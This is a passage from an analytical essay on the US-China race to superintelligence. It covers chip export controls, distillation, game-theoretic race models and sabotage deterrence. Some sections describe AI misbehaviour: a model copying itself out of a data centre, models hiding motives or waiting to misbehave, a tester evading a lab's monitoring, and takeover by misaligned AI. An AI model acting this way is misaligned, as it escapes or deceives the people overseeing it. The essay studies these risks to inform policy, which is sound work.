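The United States tries to widen its lead mainly by limiting China's access to chips. It began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips in October 2022, and Nvidia, the largest maker, responded by designing weaker ones for the Chinese market. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell one of these, the H20, which in effect stopped sales. It reversed this decision in July and soon agreed to allow sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

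In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the raw computing speed of the H20, in return for a 25 percent share. The Commerce Department set out the conditions in January 2026, including case-by-case review of licences. The Chinese government has discouraged its companies from buying some American chips, partly to help domestic makers such as Huawei. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

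Chinese laboratories still have far fewer chips than American ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, so it learns more slowly which ideas work. Smuggling helps a little. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, about 1 percent of what the big American cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025.

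Aschenbrenner expected less from the controls. He wrote in *Situational Awareness* that China could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and that these were good enough. He thought Huawei's chip was only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip in performance per dollar, and that China had a reasonable chance of producing such chips at large scale within a few years. He also expected electricity, more than chips, to limit the largest data centres, and thought China could outbuild the United States because it had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the entire capacity of the American grid.

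Aschenbrenner was right that China could outbuild the United States in power generation. China added more than 400 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, mostly solar and wind, while the United States added about 50. But so far, Chinese laboratories have been limited more by chips than by electricity. Cheap power can make up for some of the inefficiency of weaker chips, since a company can afford to run more of them. If Huawei's output grows quickly, Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, though later than he expected.

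### Methods, people and copying

Aschenbrenner predicted an American advantage in algorithms equivalent to having a cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He estimated that computing power and algorithms together improve about tenfold a year, so this advantage would amount to a lead of one to two years. China's shortage of chips would widen that lead. Chinese models are only months behind, which is hard to reconcile with a lead that large, so Chinese laboratories must have acquired or invented much of what they needed.

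He did expect China to steal the key methods if American laboratories stayed insecure. The small gap is consistent with that warning, but theft is only one of several possible explanations.

China also has plenty of able researchers. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that Western laboratories had much of the key talent and that China had driven none of the recent breakthroughs. The following year Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University traced the careers of DeepSeek's researchers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. DeepSeek also publishes detailed accounts of its methods, which laboratories elsewhere have borrowed. Even an announcement without details can help competitors by showing that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that a model could perform better by reasoning at length before it answered, but did not explain how it had trained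 the model. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

Chinese companies also use distillation, training their models on the answers of American models, which is much cheaper than learning to produce such answers from scratch. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, and it is hard to tell how much of a model's ability came from copied answers. Copying seems more useful for catching up than for overtaking, since the copier learns from a model that already exists.

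No theft of a leading American model's weights, which Aschenbrenner also feared, was publicly known by late 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because a competent thief might leave no trace. There is good evidence of other kinds of theft. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. A thief who stole a model's weights would need enough chips to run it on a large scale. With about a tenth of the world's computing power, China would probably start its own intelligence explosion with fewer automated researchers than the United States.

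Most of these routes depend on the leader releasing something. Rivals can't query a model that a laboratory keeps to itself, and few outsiders will know that a new method works. A secret project might therefore open a wider lead than recent ones, but it would have to give up the revenue from selling its best models, and theft would become the rival's main way to catch up.

### Whether China is trying to get there first

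In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected China to mount a "full-throated" effort once the Communist Party understood what AGI would mean for national power, but he did not claim that it was already racing. His position is therefore harder to refute with evidence about what China is doing now, but he needs some reason to expect the change.

According to Rendall and colleagues, University of Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes in *The most dangerous fiction* that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the chips are down*, which he published with three co-authors in 2026, examines technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and they compare it to past cases in which groups with privileged information and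 something to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats. The commission's call for a crash program, which rested on little evidence about China's aims, fits this pattern.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is a good reason to ask for better evidence before accepting that China is racing, but people who spread a claim for selfish motives may still be right. What Chinese officials and companies say and do is a better test of the claim than the motives of the people making it.

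In April 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk published a debate on the question *Is China racing to AGI?* The question is hard to answer partly because the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI in the American sense or AI with many uses. A city government that promises to support it may want a superhuman machine, or just better software for its factories.

China's national policy mostly favors putting AI to use in industry. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI development should focus on applications. The government's "AI Plus" plan, issued that August, aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the same US commission, Luong (2026) describes a Chinese commitment to open-source AI, in which wide use leads to improvements and then to still wider use, and connects it to China's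 dominance in industry.

Chinese companies have been more explicit. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a path to artificial superintelligence in September 2025. These statements show that the ambition exists in China, but they are weaker evidence of a national race, because executives also talk this way to attract investors and staff, and the government may not share their goals.

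The Chinese government might not need to pursue superintelligence itself. If Alibaba or DeepSeek built one for commercial reasons, the Communist Party could probably take control of it quickly. A capable rival company under an authoritarian government could therefore be almost as dangerous to the coalition as a state program, though it would have less money and could not draw on the country's whole supply of chips.

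China's AI spending is better evidence of its capacity than of its aims. China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in January 2025, and Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years for AI and cloud infrastructure. The House Homeland Security Committee found that state policy and capital support the spread of Chinese open-weight models abroad, which it considers a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them. All this is consistent with both a race to superintelligence and ordinary industrial policy. But American companies spend far more, which would be odd if Beijing believed that second place meant permanent defeat.

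How openly Chinese companies share their AI models is perhaps better evidence of whether China is racing than what its leaders say. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies regularly publish the weights of models close to their best. But companies that are behind have good commercial reasons to publish weights, because free models win users from stronger competitors. Chinese companies might stop if they took the lead, and some already keep their flagship models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025.

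The available evidence suggests that Chinese companies want AGI, while their government mainly wants useful AI, strong industries and independence from American chips. This evidence covers only public behaviour, so a small secret project could still exist. A full crash program would be harder to hide. Because chips are scarce, the government would probably have to take them from competing companies, whose customers and staff would notice. No such project was publicly known by early December 2026.

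If this reading is right, the United States has less need to hurry and a better chance of staying ahead, because China is not trying as hard as it could. But the lead then depends partly on Chinese restraint, which Rendall and colleagues think talk of a race could end.

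## Whether a lead buys time for safety

Claim 3 is that the coalition would use part of its lead for safety and stay in control of its AI. The leads that researchers measured in late 2026 would leave little time for this. Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would take up a quarter of the two-year lead he wanted but three-quarters of an eight-month lead, and a coalition only two months ahead could not pause that long without falling behind.

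### What a pause would buy

At the pace of progress METR measured, a six-month pause by a coalition eight months ahead would cut its advantage in the length of tasks its AI can complete from almost five times to about 1.5 times. If the coalition instead moved half its computing power to alignment for six months, and progress slowed in proportion, it would lose only three months of its lead.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains the value of time with a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built, and its safety range is the most capable AI it could build safely. Development is safe as long as the safety range stays above the frontier. Tests can warn that the frontier is about to overtake the range, but the warning is of little use unless the developer is able to stop.

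Racing also leaves less time for research between warnings. If it doubles the pace of development, each generation of models lasts half as long before a stronger one replaces it, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it in their safety work.

A pause could be much more useful if it came later, when AI is more advanced. Researchers learn most about controlling advanced AI by working with it, and they hope it will soon do much of the safety research. Six months with thousands of automated alignment researchers might achieve more than years of work by people. This is probably the best argument for racing first and pausing later. But the project would then be judging whether AI could be trusted by relying on research from AI it could not yet trust, and it would have only those six months to check that research.

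A pause for alignment would also leave other dangers in place. Alignment directly removes only one of the five catastrophic risks that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, a takeover by misaligned AI. People could still misuse an aligned system, go to war over it, or gradually hand over power to it. Dealing with these risks takes laws and agreements between governments, and six months is a short time to produce either.

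### Whether the leader would stop

Most projects would probably pause, at least for a while, if a model tried to copy itself out of a data centre. More often the evidence would be ambiguous, as in Aschenbrenner's example of unclear alignment measurements and a three-month delay. The project's leaders would see the drawbacks of the delay every day, but nobody could see a disaster it had prevented.

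The record of AI companies is not encouraging. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team, which included Aschenbrenner, to solve the alignment of superintelligence and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite press reports that the team never got the promised share. OpenAI was competing mainly with other American companies at the time. A government that believed it was racing China might be under more pressure, although it would not have to worry about losing customers.

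Evidence from 2026 suggests that a leader might not know how safe its own models are. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from very low to low, though it thought the evidence might still support the lower rating. METR reviewed that judgment in October and thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also unsure whether its own methods would reveal a higher risk.

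METR had been more positive in March. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly on the whole, with some gaps in the analysis. The two reviews covered different reports, so the contrast does not prove that control got worse. But limited capability is a poor long-term reason for confidence, because that reason weakens with each more capable model and would not apply to a superintelligence.

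Anthropic also disclosed several failures in its procedures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and unrestricted agents that ran without monitoring while they had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also let grading influence its models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its motives. A researcher who tested the company's monitoring from the inside for METR (2026) got past it with modest effort, though METR thinks current models would find this very hard.

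This evidence shows that a company that takes safety seriously can still make basic mistakes at its present pace, before any government has asked it to hurry. It isn't a reason to think Anthropic is less careful than most developers, since Anthropic publishes more about such problems than they do.

Outsiders can examine some of this work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from agents the companies use internally. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated AI research and expected the company to revise the public version. A sealed government project might shut such reviewers out to keep its secrets, which would lengthen its lead but leave fewer people in a position to tell it to stop.

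### How rivalry reduces caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how competition between teams building AI affects the precautions they take. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

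A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins safely, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If everyone knows how capable each team is, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose its lead is 0.25, a quarter of the advantage that a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the chance falls to 50 percent. In either case, the runner-up could overtake only by taking so much risk that it would rather lose.

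This result supports Aschenbrenner's view that a wide lead allows more caution, but it also shows how the effort to gain a lead could cancel that benefit. If the coalition doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 by cutting off its rival's chips, and this doubles enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, its safety level stays at 0.5. The more risk the runner-up would accept to avoid losing, the less cautious the leader can be, so talk of an "eternal 1991" could make an American project less safe if people in Beijing believed it.

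More competitors usually increase the danger. Suppose that capabilities range from 0 to 1 and no team knows its own capability or any other team's. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, both take full precautions. These results give some support to Aschenbrenner's proposal to merge the American laboratories.

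Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that giving teams more information about capabilities could also raise the risk of disaster. In their model, with two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities that range from 0 to 1.5, the chance of disaster is 25 percent if nobody knows any team's capability. It rises to 50 percent if each team knows only its own, and to about 52 percent if each team knows both. Teams that learn they are close in capability have more reason to skimp on safety.

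Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that whether public information about rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous depends on how decisive small leads are. Such information can show rivals that they are far apart, in which case they compete less. An earlier version of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead makes victory much more likely, and that otherwise it makes the race safer. Aschenbrenner expects small leads to be highly decisive during an intelligence explosion, so on his assumptions public information would make the race more dangerous.

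All these results assume that precautions slow a team down. Some safety work makes AI more useful, because customers want a coding system that repairs faults instead of hiding them, and competition should encourage this work. But customers can reward only the safety they notice, and they would have trouble telling whether a model was behaving well only because it was waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

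### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a philosophy teacher says that students who understand the argument about AI causing extinction often first ask why anyone is still building such AI. One possible answer is that each country would be worse off if it stopped alone.

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when this is true. In their model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. The first to build AGI gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c from the added danger.

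A country that accelerates while the other holds back gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c, the harm from the danger. Suppose that being first is worth 10 (A), being second is worth 2 (B), and the slower country has a 20 percent chance of winning (x). The gain is then 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. If c is below 2.4, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries accelerate even though both would be better off if neither did.

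If c is above 2.4, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it will accelerate too, since it faces the danger either way. This assumes that two racing countries create no more danger than one. If the second racer added to the danger, holding back might be better even against a racing rival. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work could change.

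They also study countries that choose in each round whether to race, until AGI arrives, and earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and mutual restraint brings better returns than mutual racing, the threat of future racing can keep both countries cautious. If AGI could arrive in the next round, that threat does little to deter racing. Restraint would therefore become harder to maintain as AGI got closer, which is when Aschenbrenner wants to use the lead. Root adds risks that accumulate over time in a later RAND model, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

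Katzke and Futerman think the danger is already great enough to change the incentives to race. They do not estimate the chance of losing control, but they argue that it is higher if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, which is the assumption that motivates the race. An AI that gave such an advantage could defeat any army, including its owner's. It would also have to overpower every other advanced AI, so it would probably have to improve extremely fast. Control methods that worked on one version might then fail on a far more capable one, and there would be little time to develop new ones.

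Faster AI progress makes a decisive lead more likely because rivals have less time to catch up, but it also makes AI harder to control because the coalition has less time to work out how. The coalition's strategy therefore needs a pace that is fast enough to secure the lead and slow enough to keep control, and nobody has shown that such a pace exists.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. They argue that the risks of war and of concentrated power at home make racing more dangerous. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that the other will. The numbers are only illustrative, and the threshold is low because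 Katzke and Futerman assign such a high value to mutual restraint.

A less lopsided game shows how much the chance of losing control matters. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing alone 5, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 1. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 4 and 2 is more than 1. Now let r be the chance of losing control if anyone races, and count losing control as worth nothing. The value of every outcome that involves racing is then multiplied by (1 − r).

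| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 × (1 − r) |
| Race | 5 × (1 − r) | 2 × (1 − r) |

When r is above 20 percent, racing alone is worth less than the 4 that a country gets if both hold back, so a country does better to hold back if it expects the other to, though it should still race if it expects the other to race. If it is unsure, it should hold back when it thinks the probability that the other will do so is at least (1 − r)/(4r).

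| Chance of losing control | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | No level is enough |
| 20 percent | 100 percent |
| 25 percent | 75 percent |
| 50 percent | 25 percent |
| 90 percent | About 3 percent |

People who agree on the structure of the game can therefore disagree completely about what to do. The answer also depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If losing control is as bad as racing alone is good, and so is worth −5 instead of 0, the 20 percent threshold falls to 10 percent. If holding back alone means permanent dictatorship and is worth 0 instead of 1, a country facing a 25 percent risk needs to be about 86 percent sure, instead of 75 percent, that its rival will hold back.

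Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows how hard trust could be. In it, American leaders estimate a 10 percent chance that their superintelligence will escape control and threaten human survival, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If they think Chinese domination would be as bad for their country as extinction, they will build it. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view of a similar choice during the Manhattan Project, saying later that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test.

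Katzke and Futerman propose verification, which they think could be enough even if it is far from perfect, because mutual restraint is worth so much. They accept that arms control often fails because inspectors either see too little to confirm compliance or so much that they learn military secrets. But they expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI and to need huge, visible data centres. That expectation seems too optimistic if companies reach superintelligence by improving the models they already sell, in data centres that also serve ordinary customers.

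### Tegmark's critique

Tegmark thinks the chance of losing control of AGI is very high. In *The Hopium Wars* he calls the entente strategy a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either builds AGI before anyone can control it, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He expects that if the US races, China almost certainly will too, and that both will cut corners.

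His main reason is that AI capabilities have advanced faster than researchers expected, while alignment has proved harder. He says companies mostly train models not to say harmful things, rather than not to want harmful things. He compares this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. Modern systems combine language models with memory, databases and other tools, and in 2024 he considered research on controlling such combinations extremely primitive.

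Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He doesn't believe companies that claim to have a secret one, because even a company that lost the race would be better off if the winner's AI were under control. This is a good point about the most important safety methods, though a company might keep a plan secret because publishing it would reveal how its models work.

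He would replace the race with national safety standards for "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control. Developers of AGI would have to give a numerical guarantee of safety before deploying it, much as American regulators require jet engines to fail less than once in a million hours. Very dangerous work would need approval even earlier. Each country would adopt such rules to protect itself, so the rules would not at first depend on trust between rivals.

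One commenter on the essay argued that people mainly disagree about whether loss of control or permanent dictatorship is the greater danger. Someone who thinks dictatorship is much more likely could accept much of Tegmark's reasoning and still want to race. Tegmark answered that building AGI without a convincing way to control it would be crazy even if dictatorship were the greater danger, since both countries could keep improving tools they could control. Another commenter objected that a controllable tool could help people build an uncontrollable system. Tegmark accepted that sensible standards would have to ban unrestricted assistants too, which would make it harder for regulators to define what is banned.

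His argument is strongest if he is right that the danger is overwhelming. At a 90 percent chance of losing control, restraint is the better choice in the game above even if the rival is very unlikely to reciprocate. But METR's reviews leave the danger from future systems uncertain, since they show neither that control is almost impossible nor that a developer would achieve it in time.

### The case against racing at a lower risk

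Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to refute the case for racing while granting many of its assumptions. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They reduce mutual racing to 1 because a race carries many risks. They then reduce racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. A rival could steal its model or sabotage it, and an intelligence explosion might leave the AI in charge instead of the country that built it.

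At this stage, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races, so racing is still the safer choice. Restraint becomes preferable only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because they think cooperation and perhaps deterrence would reduce the dangers. A country should then hold back if it is at least one-third sure that its rival will. This conclusion depends heavily on the increase from 3 to 5, which someone who doubts that Beijing would cooperate has little reason to accept.

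They also decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because one country's racing encourages the other to race. In late 2026 China showed no public sign of a crash program, which supports their view so far. But even without certainty, a country that thinks China is two-thirds likely to race by 2030 might want to start early, which could lead China to race.

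### A moratorium out of self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues ask when a country would pause out of self-interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until people can build it safely. In their model, a country can race, which carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which carries none. They base the figure on surveys of AI researchers. Whether pausing is in a country's interest depends on how bad losing control would be, how large the front-runner's lead is, how much of an advantage winning brings, and how sure the countries are that superintelligence is possible.

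They describe four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both countries pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust each will pause if it expects the other to. In Subversion the front-runner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to catch up.

Their formulas show how harmful losing control has to be for countries to pause. Suppose the winner takes everything, two countries are level and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, and a safe win is worth 1. If the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever it expects the other to do. People who think human extinction is far worse than losing a contest between states would put the harm well above 8.9, but governments may not.

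Now suppose the front-runner would have a 90 percent chance of winning if both countries made the same choice. Once the cost reaches about 1, the front-runner will pause even if the laggard races, but the laggard keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.7. Between these values, the front-runner's pause lowers its chance of winning from 90 to 67 percent. Any catastrophe would then come from the laggard, which is the less cautious country. In this model, Aschenbrenner is right that a comfortable lead makes the front-runner more willing to pause, but the pause also makes racing more attractive to the laggard.

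Roussel and colleagues find hope in rising public concern and in the AI safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. These show that people take the danger more seriously, but not that a government would give up a lead. The model also makes a moratorium look too attractive, because a country that pauses can still win and, if it wins, has no chance of losing control. A real moratorium would delay the benefits and might leave some of the danger in place when it ended.

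They also assume that the race stops once one country has built superintelligence. The loser might carry on, with fewer precautions and more reason to hurry. A coalition that used its lead to pause for safety work would therefore need either an agreement that its rival would keep or a way to slow the rival down without starting a war.

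## Deterrence by sabotage

Pausing for safety would also give the coalition's rivals more time to interfere. Claim 4 is that these rivals will not stop the coalition by force. In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would probably sabotage a bid for AI dominance, and that the prospect of sabotage could deter states from making one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

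### Why rivals would act

Suppose an American project is about to start an intelligence explosion and China has nothing similar. If the project succeeds, the United States might be able to overpower China, perhaps despite its nuclear weapons. If nobody can control the AI, China is in as much danger as the United States. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that Chinese leaders would see a threat to their survival in both cases, and so would have a reason to disable the project before anyone knew how it would turn out. An American government that expected this might decide not to start.

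*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the three authors' article in TIME, makes the point to American readers by reversing the roles. It argues that the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres if China were close to superintelligence. The authors expect Xi Jinping to do the same if the United States were close, and Vladimir Putin too, since Russia has little chance of getting there first.

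The danger of losing control of AI matters here because no promise of good behaviour removes it. Chinese leaders could trust the United States completely and still fear an accident. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to the critics of MAIM, that even American allies would have reason to worry. This part of the argument also holds if Fearon is right that AI could not overcome nuclear deterrence, because an AI that nobody controls could do terrible damage without giving any state a decisive advantage.

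Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which the US-China commission had recommended a few months earlier. Such a project could succeed only if rivals accepted lasting inferiority or the risk of a disaster and did nothing. It would also remove any doubt about American aims. A Chinese analyst can now suppose that a new American data centre will serve office workers and students, but would find that harder to believe of a sealed government site with much of the country's computing power.

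"Superintelligence Strategy" combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness means staying strong in AI and its supply chain without seeking a monopoly.

### The ladder of responses

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation ladder for rivals that starts with spying, which governments already do. The next step is covert interference, such as tampering that makes a training run go wrong for no obvious reason. Rivals could then move to open cyberattacks on data centres, physical strikes on them, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

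David Abecassis analysed the proposal in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. He argues that starting with a mild measure gives the target a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether that measure is enough. A state that has already carried out a small attack is also easier to believe when it threatens a larger one.

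*Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests ways to keep this competition from turning into a war. States would tell one another which projects they would attack and how they might escalate. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Inspectors, perhaps with the help of AI, would check whether a data centre was running ordinary commercial services or something more threatening.

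One counterintuitive measure is that states should avoid protecting their AI projects too well. If one state began hardening its data centres against any attack, its rivals might strike before it finished, because they would otherwise lose their means of stopping its project. Deliberate vulnerability has a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each could still retaliate.

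If Chinese intelligence can watch and disrupt a laboratory, it can probably also copy a model from it. Other thieves might get in too, including some whom the nonproliferation policy is meant to keep out. Aschenbrenner and *America's Superintelligence Project* call for a project that rivals can neither enter nor damage. But under MAIM, the security measures that protect the coalition's lead would also be the ones that most alarm its rivals.

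### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM is named after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers both have a second-strike capability. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before the feared capability exists. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Abecassis uses a standard distinction between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. Punishment threatens consequences that make an action not worth taking, such as nuclear retaliation, while denial threatens to make the action fail. MAIM relies mostly on denial on the lower steps of its ladder and on punishment at the top, where attacks spread beyond AI.

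In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) set out seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and find none of them clearly present for AI. For example, a state under nuclear attack can see the missiles, knows who fired them, and can rely on having weapons left for a devastating response. With AI, the warning signs are vague, the source of an attack may be impossible to establish, and a counterattack might fail.

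Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not need all of this. It does not depend on retaliation, so it does not require weapons that survive a first strike. The target also does not have to know who attacked it, because the prospect of losing the project deters it whoever is responsible. This answers those two points well.

But acting first also removes much of what made the nuclear standoff calm. A president unsure whether the Soviet Union had launched its missiles could wait, because American submarines could still retaliate the next day. Under MAIM, a leader who waits for better information may lose the chance to act. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is less durable than MAD. They hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to verifiable arrangements.

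### Whether rivals could see the project

A state can sabotage a dangerous project only if it knows about it. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that such projects are hard to detect, because chips and data centres, which are fairly easy to count, are only part of what produces progress. New algorithms and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter as much, and they don't show up in satellite images. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, apparently because the intelligence agencies had not warned them.

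Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress would be dangerous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and wrongly concludes that it is racing ahead, when China is preparing a national cloud computing service. American sabotage then starts a needless conflict. In the opposite case, American spies miss a new kind of model and China reaches superintelligence unopposed. Since missing a real threat could be the worse mistake, a frightened government might strike on weak evidence, or because it expects its rival to think the same way.

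Arnold adds that the work may be spread over many laboratories and sites, and that a breakthrough could come faster than analysts can interpret it. A country also can't tell whether a rival's spy came to monitor its progress or to steal its research, because a spy who learns how close it is to superintelligence has probably also learned something that would help his own country get there. Both sides would also have an incentive to spread false reports understating their progress.

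Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. They reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had ever thought of MAIM. They also think rivals can see quite a lot. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and giving off so much heat that they would be hard to put underground, and security at most laboratories is lax. They propose more inspection, including ways to verify where chips are.

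I find the first part of this reply only partly convincing. The fear would exist without MAIM, but a false alarm does more harm if both governments have agents in place and attack plans ready. The second part is probably right about a crash program, whose power supply would be hard to hide. It is less reassuring for existing data centres that switch to AI research.

Inspections could reveal such a switch, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI's Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to attack a project it can't see, yet it would need the threat to get permission to look. It could instead threaten other things, such as ordinary data centres, but this would resemble blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to rely at first on what spies can already find out, and to lead to inspections later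 as governments come to prefer them to an uncontrolled race. That could happen, but only if years of tense spying passed without a serious mistake.

### Whether there is a line to cross

Deterrence also requires each side to know what would provoke the other. Hendrycks has proposed a red line at what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. He thinks this would take months, long enough for rivals to detect and disrupt it.

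MIRI's analysis sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, and Abecassis considers the lack of a usable red line the main weakness of MAIM. He has several objections to the red line Hendrycks suggests, which is fully automated research. It comes so late that a state waiting for it would have almost no margin for error if the intelligence explosion turned out to be fast. A laboratory could also approach it by small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. AI might write the code in the first month and choose some of the experiments in the next, and a year later people would be approving results they no longer understood.

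Drawing the line earlier, at the development of models that could do such research, brings other problems. A company might train a model to be good at programming for its customers and find that it had also become good at AI research. Even the developers can't predict how capable a model will be, and its abilities can grow after training as people find better ways to use it. A foreign government would have to judge those abilities from a distance.

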